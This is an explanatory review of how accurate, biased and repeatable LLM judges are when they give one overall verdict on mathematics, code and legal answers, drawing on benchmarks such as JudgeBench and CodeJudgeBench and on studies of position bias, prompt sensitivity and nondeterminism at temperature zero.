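# Biases and instability of LLM judges that give one overall verdict on mathematics, code and legal analysis

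## What is a holistic LLM judge, and how are its errors measured?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text. People now use LLMs to write proofs, computer programs and legal memoranda, and often use another LLM to check the results. An LLM judge is an LLM that a user prompts to evaluate answers, usually those of other models. Judging is holistic when the prompt asks for one overall score, or one preference between two answers, in a single pass, without separate verdicts on separate criteria. The quality of a chat answer is largely a matter of taste, but an answer in mathematics, programming or law can read well and still be wrong because one step fails, so it is unclear how much to trust a one-pass verdict in these fields.

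### What the judge receives and returns

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described the two formats that have since become standard. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score or a pass/fail verdict. An invented prompt for a small programming problem might read:

```
Problem: Write a Python function is_leap(year) that returns True
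if the year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar.

Solution:
    def is_leap(year):
        return year % 4 == 0

Rate the overall quality of this solution from 1 to 10.
Explain briefly, then give the rating.
```

The function is right about 2023 and 2024 and wrong about 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and says which is better. The same problem becomes a pairwise one if the user replaces everything after the problem statement:

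```
Solution A:
    return year % 4 == 0

Solution B:
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

Which solution is better? Answer A, B or tie.
```

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents pointwise judging as y = LLM(I, Q, R), where I is the instruction, Q the question, R the response and y the score. In pairwise judging, there are two responses and y is a preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) adds the judge's settings to the inputs, such as the choice of model and the order of the answers. Ideally, none of these settings would affect the verdict, but in most known faults of LLM judges, one of them does.

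A holistic judge may write an explanation before its verdict, and many prompts require one, but it is holistic because it combines everything into a single number or letter. In their default pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail without weights, and ask the judge for one choice. A thoroughly commented leap-year function that fails on 1900 could therefore lose on accuracy and still win overall. For mathematics, they used a narrower prompt that mentions only correctness and helpfulness, and they instructed the judge to solve the problem itself first.

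### Where people use these verdicts

LLM judges are best known for their use in benchmarks, which compare models on a fixed set of questions. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 raters, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on answers to the 80 questions in their benchmark, MT-Bench. A judge model can judge every pair of answers at a fraction of the cost. Ye and colleagues note that developers also use verdicts as rewards in training. A flaw in the judge does more damage there, because a model trained on its verdicts will tend to produce more of whatever the judge overrates.

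A third use is choosing among candidate solutions. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models produce ten answers to each problem in mathematics, code and instruction following, and asked judges to pick the best one. Pairwise judging compares every pair of answers, which takes 45 comparisons, and gives an answer a point for each win. Pointwise judging takes ten ratings from 1 to 5, but several answers often tie for the top rating, which leaves no single best answer.

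Code can be checked without a judge by running unit tests, which feed the program an input and check its output. A good set of tests makes a judge largely unnecessary, but tests do not always exist. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeJudgeBench* that even when they do, maintaining safe environments to run large numbers of solutions is expensive. A mathematical proof has no output to check unless somebody writes it in a formal language, and expert graders are slow and expensive.

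### Why study judges on mathematics and code

If a judge prefers one chatbot's replies to another's in 70% of cases, it may be biased towards that chatbot's style, or the replies may be better. Open-ended chat has no independent standard for deciding between these explanations. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes the same point about judges that favour their own answers. A model whose answers are always better than a weak rival's is right to prefer them every time, and the early studies could not distinguish this from bias.

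In mathematics and code, a judge's errors can be measured against ground truth, a label of correctness obtained without the judge. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems with known final answers and programming problems with tests, and measured judge accuracy only on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. If both answers are correct, the choice depends on style, and if both are wrong, neither choice is right. When only one is correct, a vote for the other is an error, whatever caused it.

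Jiang and colleagues built their benchmark similarly. They had strong models write several solutions to each of 1,055 competition problems, then ran the unit tests. They counted a solution as good if it passed every test and bad otherwise. For each problem with both kinds of solution, they paired one good and one bad solution at random. Together with similar tasks on repairing code and writing tests, this gave 5,352 pairs.

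These labels can miss errors. Tests that omit the year 1900 will label the faulty leap-year function correct. A known final answer is an even weaker check on reasoning, because a solution can reach the right number by a bad argument. Ye and colleagues count the failure to notice such bad steps as a separate bias, and a benchmark that checks only final answers cannot detect it. Grading whole proofs therefore still takes human experts. The measured accuracies also come mostly from problems with tests or known answers, while people need judges for problems that have neither.

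Researchers can test a judge without any labels by changing something irrelevant and comparing the two verdicts. Ye and colleagues, for instance, pad an answer or insert a fake citation. The test reveals a bias if the verdict changes. Otherwise, it shows only that this particular change had no effect, and the judge may have been wrong both times.

### Random instability and systematic bias

A judge can err in two ways. Random instability means that it returns different verdicts when given the same prompt again. Systematic bias means that its verdicts lean in a predictable direction, such as towards the first answer or the longer one.

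*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested instability by having Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove chance from a model's choice of words. The verdicts still flipped at an average rate of 6.4%. All the flips occurred in ten of the pairs, and the overall winner between the two models being compared was the same in every run.

If an unstable judge tends to favour the better verdict, a majority vote over several runs will usually recover it, but if the judge is biased towards the wrong verdict, more runs only make that verdict look more certain. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran identical prompts several times before they drew conclusions from swapping the answers, because a verdict that changes after a swap shows little about the effect of answer order if it would have changed anyway. Yagubyan separates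 two further sources of variation, the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge model. Neither fits neatly under instability or bias, since each version of the prompt may give perfectly repeatable verdicts that contradict those from another version.

### Measures for pairs of answers

Each labelled pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the judge picks the correct answer, and guessing gives 50%. Repeat consistency is the share of cases in which the judge gives the same verdict when an identical prompt is run again. Swap consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer after the two answers change places.

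A judge that always picks the first answer scores 100% when the correct answer always comes first and 0% when it always comes second, so it averages 50% over both orders. Its repeat consistency is 100% because rerunning it gives the same verdict, but its swap consistency is 0% because swapping the answers always changes which one it picks. The table compares it with two other useless judges that also average 50%.

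| Rule the judge follows | Accuracy, correct answer first | Accuracy, correct answer second | Accuracy, both orders | Repeat consistency | Swap consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the first answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pick the longer answer, where length is unrelated to correctness | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The judge that decides by length passes both consistency checks even though it ignores the mathematics. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) call the combination of high repeatability and strong position bias the "consistency–bias paradox". They found it in two of the judges they tested, though in a milder form than in the first row.

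Published figures also depend on how the verdicts are combined. Jiang and colleagues test each pair in both orders and average the results, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%. Chen and colleagues merge the two verdicts into one and call contradictory verdicts a tie. A tie does not count as picking the correct answer, so the same judge scores 0%.

Papers also measure repeat consistency in different ways. Shi and colleagues take the share of runs that gave the most frequent verdict on each question and average it over all questions. Yagubyan's flip rate is one minus that share for a single question. If nine runs in ten favour A, the flip rate is 10%. But two runs drawn at random from those ten disagree 20% of the time, so a paper that counts disagreeing pairs will report twice the instability from the same data.

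### Measures for single answers

When the judge passes or fails one answer at a time, two rates matter. Acceptance of correct work is the share of correct answers that it passes, and rejection of incorrect work is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports the complements of these rates, false rejection of correct code and false acceptance of buggy code. A single accuracy figure can hide a very low value of one rate when the other is high. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about high-school students' faulty programs, and found acceptance of correct work above 96% with rejection of incorrect work below 25%. If 90% of the work were correct, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would have an overall accuracy of about 89%, but it would pass three quarters of the incorrect work.

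For numerical marks, the mean signed grading error is the average of the judge's mark minus the expert's mark. A positive value means that the judge marks too generously, but errors in opposite directions cancel. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), a signed coefficient averaged −0.37 for human-written code, because the judges underrated its correctness, and was positive for every model's code. A single average over all the code would have obscured this difference. Averaging the errors without their signs prevents cancelling, but no longer shows whether the judge is too generous or too harsh. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses an unsigned average, the mean absolute deviation, to measure how far scores move when only the scoring prompt changes.

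Raw agreement with an expert flatters a judge, because any two graders agree on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 matched 94.0% of the labels on RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs, with a kappa of 0.879.

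On a scale of marks, plain kappa treats a 6 in place of a 7 as no better than a 0 in place of a 7. Quadratic weighted kappa corrects this by squaring the differences:

κ = 1 − D/E

Here D is the average squared difference between the two graders' marks on the same answers, and E is the average squared difference if their marks were paired at random. On a proof marked from 0 to 7, a miss by three marks counts nine times as much as a miss by one. Kappa drops when a judge is consistently too generous, but it does not show the direction of the error, so the signed error needs to be reported with it. Kappa also depends on the batch of work. If nearly every proof deserves the same mark, E is small, and even slight errors lower kappa.

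### The claim about logic-intensive tasks

In the study that popularised LLM judges, Zheng and colleagues named position bias, verbosity bias (a preference for longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing) and self-enhancement bias, which many later papers call self-preference. They also found that LLM judges graded mathematics poorly, including elementary problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately.

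In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) claim that holistic judges are highly sensitive to prompt format and reasoning style, which leads to unstable performance and "systematic biases, particularly in logic-intensive domains such as mathematics and coding". In their introduction, they add legal analysis to the list and write more cautiously that holistic judgments "may fail" to capture the structured reasoning these fields require. They use the claim to motivate their own method, which scores each criterion separately.

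He and colleagues refer to prior studies in their sentence about mathematics and coding but cite none. They make a similar remark about prompt formats in their introduction and cite Chiang and Lee's *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), which tested one model, ChatGPT, on news summaries and dialogue replies. Chiang and Lee found that the correlation between ChatGPT's ratings of a summary's coherence and human ratings depended on the prompt. It was 0.344 when the model could output only a number, and 0.635 when it had to analyse the summary first. But their data contain no mathematics, code or law, and they warned that their observations might not carry over to other tasks.

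The claim is thinly cited but could still be true. It combines several assertions that need different evidence. Repeating runs and swapping the order of answers can show that holistic judges are unstable and biased. Showing that they are "particularly" so on logical tasks requires testing the same judges with the same measures on both logical and non-logical tasks. Even then, a gap might arise only because the mathematics problems were harder or the competing answers were closer in quality. Showing that the holistic format is to blame also requires a comparison with a judge that scores separate criteria on the same answers.

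## How accurate are these judges on mathematics and code, and does reasoning first help?

JudgeBench comes closest to comparing the same judges on logical and non-logical tasks. It contains pairs of answers in general knowledge, logic puzzles, mathematics and programming, each with one right and one wrong answer.

### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took both the right and the wrong answer in each pair from one model, GPT-4o. They sampled several answers to each question and kept the question only if GPT-4o had got it right at least once and wrong at least once. It would have been easier to take the right answers from a strong model and the wrong ones from a weak model, but a judge could then score well by recognising the stronger model's style, without checking the answers.

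The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The logic puzzles and mathematics come from the LiveBench benchmark, and the programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which collects them from coding contests. Automatic checkers sometimes mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, so Tan and colleagues also had a second model check every answer, and dropped any answer on which the two checks disagreed. This left 350 pairs, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 code.

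The way the pairs were selected makes them hard to judge, especially for the model that wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. As a judge, Claude was 64.3% accurate on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% accurate on its own. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, so Claude's mistakes were probably harder to spot in general.

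The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that guesses at random between the two answers each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of the pairs. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the level of guessing, which is correct only for a judge whose guesses ignore the order, such as one that always picks the longer answer.

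The table gives some of the original results in per cent. The plain prompt asks only for a preference. All the other rows use a longer prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer before analysing the two candidates. The last two rows are reasoning models, trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Code | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
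| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.8 | 54.1 | 69.6 | 50.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.4 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 47.1 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

These models are now outdated, but the pattern across subjects is still useful. Of the 13 models that Tan and colleagues ran with the longer prompt, 12 judged mathematics more accurately than knowledge. Six of the nine ordinary models did worse on code than on knowledge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on code was close to chance. All four reasoning models did better on code than on knowledge, by roughly 20 points or more. The claim that LLM judges were especially bad at code was therefore reasonable for many ordinary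 models in 2024, but the same claim about mathematics was already wrong on this benchmark.

### The same comparison with judges from 2026

He et al., whose claim about logic-intensive domains is at issue, ran newer judges on both sets of pairs. In their baseline, which they call direct scoring, the judge gives each answer one overall mark, with no separate criteria. On a scale from 1 to 10, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, agreed with the labels on 69.8% of the 620 pairs, and the larger gpt-oss-120b agreed on 75.8%. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model agreed on 82.7%, and the 35-billion-parameter one on 87.4%. Using a scale from 1 to 5 changed each figure by less than two percentage points. He et al. describe their measure only as agreement with the labels, so these figures may not be strictly comparable with the 2024 ones.

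The next table shows the direct-scoring accuracies by subject from their appendix, on the 1–10 scale, first for the GPT-4o pairs and then for the Claude pairs. The appendix has no combined row for the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, so the last column gives approximate figures calculated by subtracting the other groups from the overall results.

| Judge | LiveBench mathematics | LiveBench reasoning | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro, all subjects |
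|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.1 / 67.6 | 73.5 / 80.4 | 83.3 / 74.2 | 64 / 62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.5 / 76.5 | 88.8 / 84.3 | 92.9 / 67.7 | 67 / 66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.1 / 85.3 | 95.9 / 88.2 | 78.6 / 58.1 | 78 / 80 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.3 / 91.2 | 93.9 / 96.1 | 92.9 / 77.4 | 84 / 83 |

In both sets, every judge was more accurate on mathematics and logic puzzles than on the MMLU-Pro questions, the opposite of what the phrase "particularly in logic-intensive domains" suggests. The results for code are less clear. The two gpt-oss models judged code more accurately than MMLU-Pro, but on the Claude pairs both Qwen models judged it less accurately, with Qwen3.5-9B scoring 58.1% on code against about 80% on MMLU-Pro. That gap is based on 31 pairs of programs, but it is large enough to be hard to attribute to chance, and the same model was also weak on code on the 1–5 scale (73.8% and 67.7%).

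The results for individual MMLU-Pro subjects are much less reliable, because each subject has only 11 pairs per set and a single verdict changes accuracy by about nine percentage points. For instance, gpt-oss-20b scores 54.5% on biology in both sets, and 45.5% and 36.4% on psychology, far below its results in mathematics and code. The biology score is 6 correct out of 11, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 28% and 79%. The pooled column is a fairer comparison, with 154 pairs in each set.

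Even the pooled figures do not prove that logic is easier to judge, because the questions differ in difficulty and a judge can work out a sum it has never seen but not a fact it does not know. The figures do rule out the simple claim that direct scoring fails on mathematics but works well elsewhere.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lends the claim some support. It had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges picked different overall winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons on average, after two judges with severe position bias were excluded. They agreed only 66% of the time on which answer had the more correct final result, compared with 91.5% on harmfulness. So judges do seem to disagree about correctness more than about most qualities. Part of this must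 come from selecting cases where the judges chose different winners, because correctness weighs heavily in an overall verdict and those judges will often have differed on it.

### How a wrong answer misleads the judge

A judge can misgrade answers to a problem it can solve. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions with answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, giving 20 verdicts per prompt. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

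With the default prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20. With a chain-of-thought prompt, which instructed it to solve the problem itself before grading, it failed 6 times. In many of those 6 failures, GPT-4 copied a mistake from one of the candidate answers into its own solution, because the answers were already in the prompt while it solved the problem.

Zheng and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to solve each problem without seeing the candidate answers, then put its solution into the judging prompt as a reference. The failures fell to 3 out of 20. Because GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, this method added no outside knowledge and only kept the model from seeing the wrong answers before it had solved the problem.

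There are only ten questions, and the results for the two orders of each question are hardly independent. The drop from 14 to 6 is still large enough to take seriously. The drop from 6 to 3 is too small for that, although the repeated mistakes make it plausible.

The JudgeBench results for GPT-4o show the same pattern on a larger sample. The longer prompt also has the judge write its own answer while it can see the candidate answers. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised the number of correct verdicts from 37 to 42 out of 56 on mathematics and from 68 to 78 out of 154 on knowledge. On code, the number fell from 26 to 25 out of 42. Writing out a solution may help less on code because a correct program can look nothing like the judge's own, whereas correct solutions to a calculation all end in the same number.

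### Reasoning models as judges of code

By 2025, the code pairs in JudgeBench were too easy to reveal differences between strong judges. Jiang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro on these pairs, and built CodeJudgeBench partly for this reason. Its wrong answers come from models stronger than GPT-4o, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors tend to be subtler.

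The benchmark has three tasks. In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge sees a contest problem and two programs and must pick the correct one. In code repair (2,409 pairs), it also sees a faulty program with its error message, and the candidates are two attempted fixes. In test generation (840 pairs), each candidate is a unit test with an input and an expected output, and one of the two expected outputs is wrong. The judge sees no program in this last task, so it has to work out the correct output from the problem statement alone.

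Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges, and all 17 reasoning models scored higher than the other nine. The worst reasoning model averaged 62.6% over the three tasks, and the best of the others averaged 59.1%. Guessing would score 50%, because they average the two orders. Qwen3-8B, a general reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, beat all the non-reasoning models trained specially for judging, which had up to 70 billion. Special training for judging did not help the reasoning models either. RM-R1-32B, which was trained for judging, averaged 62.6%, while the general-purpose QwQ-32B averaged 76.4%.

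| Judge | Reasoning model | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 53.2 | 57.9 | 53.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | no | 58.9 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 57.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | yes | 67.1 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
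| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |

The general-purpose judges without reasoning training also wrote before deciding, because the prompt asked them for their own reference answer. The comparison is therefore between a short chain of thought prompted by the instructions and a long one learned in training, in which the model can notice a mistake and go back. Reasoning models also tend to be newer and stronger in other ways, so the comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are a closer match because they are the same size and come from the same Qwen2.5 family. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, leads by ten points.

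The clearest evidence that the reasoning itself matters comes from testing one model at several settings. In Tan and colleagues' tests, o3-mini judged 35 of the 42 code pairs correctly at low reasoning effort, 39 at medium and all 42 at high. From low to high effort, its accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 69% to 90%, but it got only two more of the 56 mathematics pairs right and seven more of the 154 knowledge pairs. Longer reasoning helped most where a judge can trace the steps of a program or a puzzle, though mathematics had little room left to improve. This fits with Tan and colleagues' observation that a model's overall accuracy as a judge is close to its accuracy in solving the same questions.

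A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the code. Jiang and colleagues tested 12 judges, which averaged 79% accuracy on pairs of programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of them, QwQ-32B, scored 88% on the first and 66% on the second. Either Gemini's errors were subtler or the judges reacted to its style. In both cases, a judge's accuracy on one model's code is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another's.

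Small error rates per pair also add up when a judge chooses from a larger set. Jiang and colleagues sampled five programs for each problem and counted a correct program as recognised only if the judge preferred it to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 82% of the correct programs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42% of its own.

### One program at a time

The results so far on CodeJudgeBench come from pairwise judging. Jiang and colleagues also had ten reasoning models mark each program separately from 1 to 5, then compared the two marks in each pair. The marks were equal in about half of the pairs. QwQ-32B gave the correct program a higher mark than the incorrect one in 46% of pairs, a lower mark in 7% and an equal mark in 47%. In pairwise judging, it chose the correct program 77% of the time.

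Ties explain most of this difference but not all. If ties were broken at random, QwQ-32B would reach about 69% from its separate marks, still about eight points below its pairwise result. Qwen3-32B would reach 64%, compared with 75% pairwise. A judge that sees both programs can check which is right at the point where they differ, while a judge that sees only one has to find the bug without that clue.

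Jiang and colleagues conclude that pairwise judging suits code better, but the accuracy of many of the judges depended on which program came first. Pairwise judging also requires a second program, which someone checking whether a single program works does not have. A five-point scale is an odd choice for that case, because a program either does what the problem asks or does not.

### What a single written score leaves out

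Some of the ties come from the way users read the score, and not from the judge's inability to tell the answers apart. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. At the point where the score belongs, it therefore has a probability for each possible mark. The usual practice is to take the most probable mark, called the mode, and to throw the rest away. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this with the mean of the whole distribution:

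mean = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K)

Here K is the highest mark and P(k) is the probability of the mark k. Suppose that a judge marks the two leap-year functions from 1 to 5, with these invented probabilities:

| Function | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in all years | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Wrong in 1900 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 | 3.3 |

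Both functions get a written score of 5, but the mean of the score distribution is lower for the faulty one because the judge put substantial probability on low marks.

Wang and colleagues tested four models without reasoning training, from GPT-4o down to models with 7 billion parameters, on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The gains were especially large on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which consists of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions and correct and buggy code. When the models gave each answer a separate mark from 1 to 9 without explaining it, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy there from 80.3% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 64.8% to 81.9%.

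Ties account for most of the improvement. On RewardBench as a whole, Llama-3.1-8B's written scores tied in 35% of pairs, and in those pairs the mean was still higher for the right answer 69% of the time. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's written scores tied slightly more often, and its overall accuracy with them fell from 84.0% to 81.7%.

Wang and colleagues then found that when models wrote a brief chain of thought before giving a mark, they put much more of their probability on a single mark. On the nine-point scale, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution fell from about 0.8 marks to about 0.3. They suggest that the model commits to one line of reasoning, which removes the probability it would otherwise have given to other marks. The mean of the distribution then carries little more information than the written score.

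In these tests, reasoning first often reduced accuracy. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers separately on the reasoning part of RewardBench, comparing its mean scores gave the right verdict in 81.9% of cases without an explanation and 70.2% with one. For GPT-4o the difference was only one point. But an explanation usually helped the small models when they chose directly between two answers. Llama-3.1-8B was then right in 64.6% of cases without an explanation and 78.3% with one, again using the probabilities.

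This result does not necessarily contradict Zheng and colleagues, who found that a chain of thought more than halved the failures in mathematics, because the two prompts asked for different things. Zheng and colleagues had the judge solve the problem, which can settle whether an answer is right. Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation of the verdict, which a model can produce without checking any steps. Their result therefore gives more reason to doubt short explanations than to doubt reasoning.

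Wang and colleagues did not test reasoning models, so it is also unclear how well the method works on them. These models always write a long chain of thought before the verdict. If that narrows the distribution in the same way, taking the mean will resolve few of the ties that Jiang and colleagues found. The method also requires token probabilities, which a user who receives only the text does not have.

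### Judges tested in late 2026

More reasoning does not always make a judge more accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares recent judges, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, at default and low reasoning effort. On a task of classifying accuracy, they were right 96.5% of the time at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. On the ambiguous items, they were right 64.2% of the time at default effort and 64.5% at low effort. These results are for the task as a whole, not for mathematics or code, and the judges still do some reasoning at low effort. The results suggest that once a judge reasons at all, the amount may matter less than it did for o3-mini on code.

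Full proofs remain much harder to grade than final answers. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the mark by a certain number of points, such as using a lemma without justification. Experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Agreement between two expert graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.76.

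They ran 14 models on these solutions, generally in reasoning mode and at high effort if the model had that setting. Given only the problem and the solution, the best model reached a kappa of 0.53 with the expert marks. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, none reached 0.70, a minimum that Ospanov and colleagues take from research on automated scoring in education.

These results may fall short of the high accuracies on JudgeBench partly because a final answer makes judging easier. A judge that can solve the problem only has to compare its own answer with the two candidates. A proof has no final answer to compare, since the question already states what must be proved, so the judge has to check the argument for errors. Without the marking scheme, a judge that spots an unjustified lemma still has to guess whether to deduct one point or four, so some of the disagreement is about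 how serious a mistake is, not whether it exists. With 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 0.53 and the experts' 0.76 is large.

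## Does the verdict change when the judge is rerun or the prompt is reworded?

Most published accuracies come from one run of one prompt. Another run, or another sensible prompt, could change many verdicts and still give nearly the same accuracy, because verdicts that become correct offset those that become wrong. Anyone who relies on a single verdict needs to know how often it would change.

### Fifty runs of the same comparison

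Yagubyan took 29 questions from ten categories, including three each in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and collected one answer to each question from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair of answers 50 times at the default temperature of 1, at which a model draws each token at random according to its probability.

The flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differed from the judge's most frequent one. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were 4% and 6%, so most of the flips came from a minority of questions. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent verdict was a tie, which it gave in only 44% of runs. The next table shows averages of Yagubyan's results for individual questions, in per cent.

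| Category | Questions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Coding | 3 | 39 | 22 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 11 | 32 |
| Writing | 3 | 28 | 13 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Five other categories | 14 | 6 | 10 |

The two judges' flip rates average 23% and 25% on the nine questions in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and 9% for both judges on the other 20 questions. These averages are consistent with the claim by He et al. that holistic judges are especially unstable on logical tasks, but nine questions are very few, and Yagubyan found no significant difference between the categories for either judge.

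A bigger problem is that Yagubyan deliberately picked pairs in which both answers were good. The judges' separate marks averaged 9.3 out of 10 for one side and 9.4 for the other. A judge that switches between two working programs has made no error. The study has no correctness labels, so it cannot show how many flips were between a right answer and a wrong one.

The separate marks also varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for the same answer. The average gap between the two answers' mean marks was smaller, at 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a single 9 for one answer and a single 8 for the other is weak evidence that the first is better. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found low agreement between a judge's repeated ratings, though of general text.

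### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same verdict

At temperature zero, a model always takes the most probable token, so identical prompts should produce identical verdicts. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons ten times at this setting, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, with one question at 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's computers. But Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the prompts were not identical, and the judge's sensitivity to order could by itself explain the 50% rate.

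*Pinned and Still Unstable* avoids this problem by keeping the order fixed. In its main experiment, four judges compared ten models with a baseline on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Ayyagari ran every comparison ten times at temperature zero. Two runs disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

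The usual explanation begins with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the sum. Suppose it keeps three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, the computer rounds 100.4 to 100 twice. In the second, it adds the small numbers first, then rounds 100.8 to 101. A language model performs a vast number of such additions to compute the probability of each token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that with BF16, a common low-precision number format, a model's output depends on the type of processor, how several processors share the work and how many requests they handle together.

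Rounding makes two runs differ only if the computer adds the numbers in a different order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that providers group requests from many users into batches, and that the size of a batch can change this order. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on what other users send at that moment.

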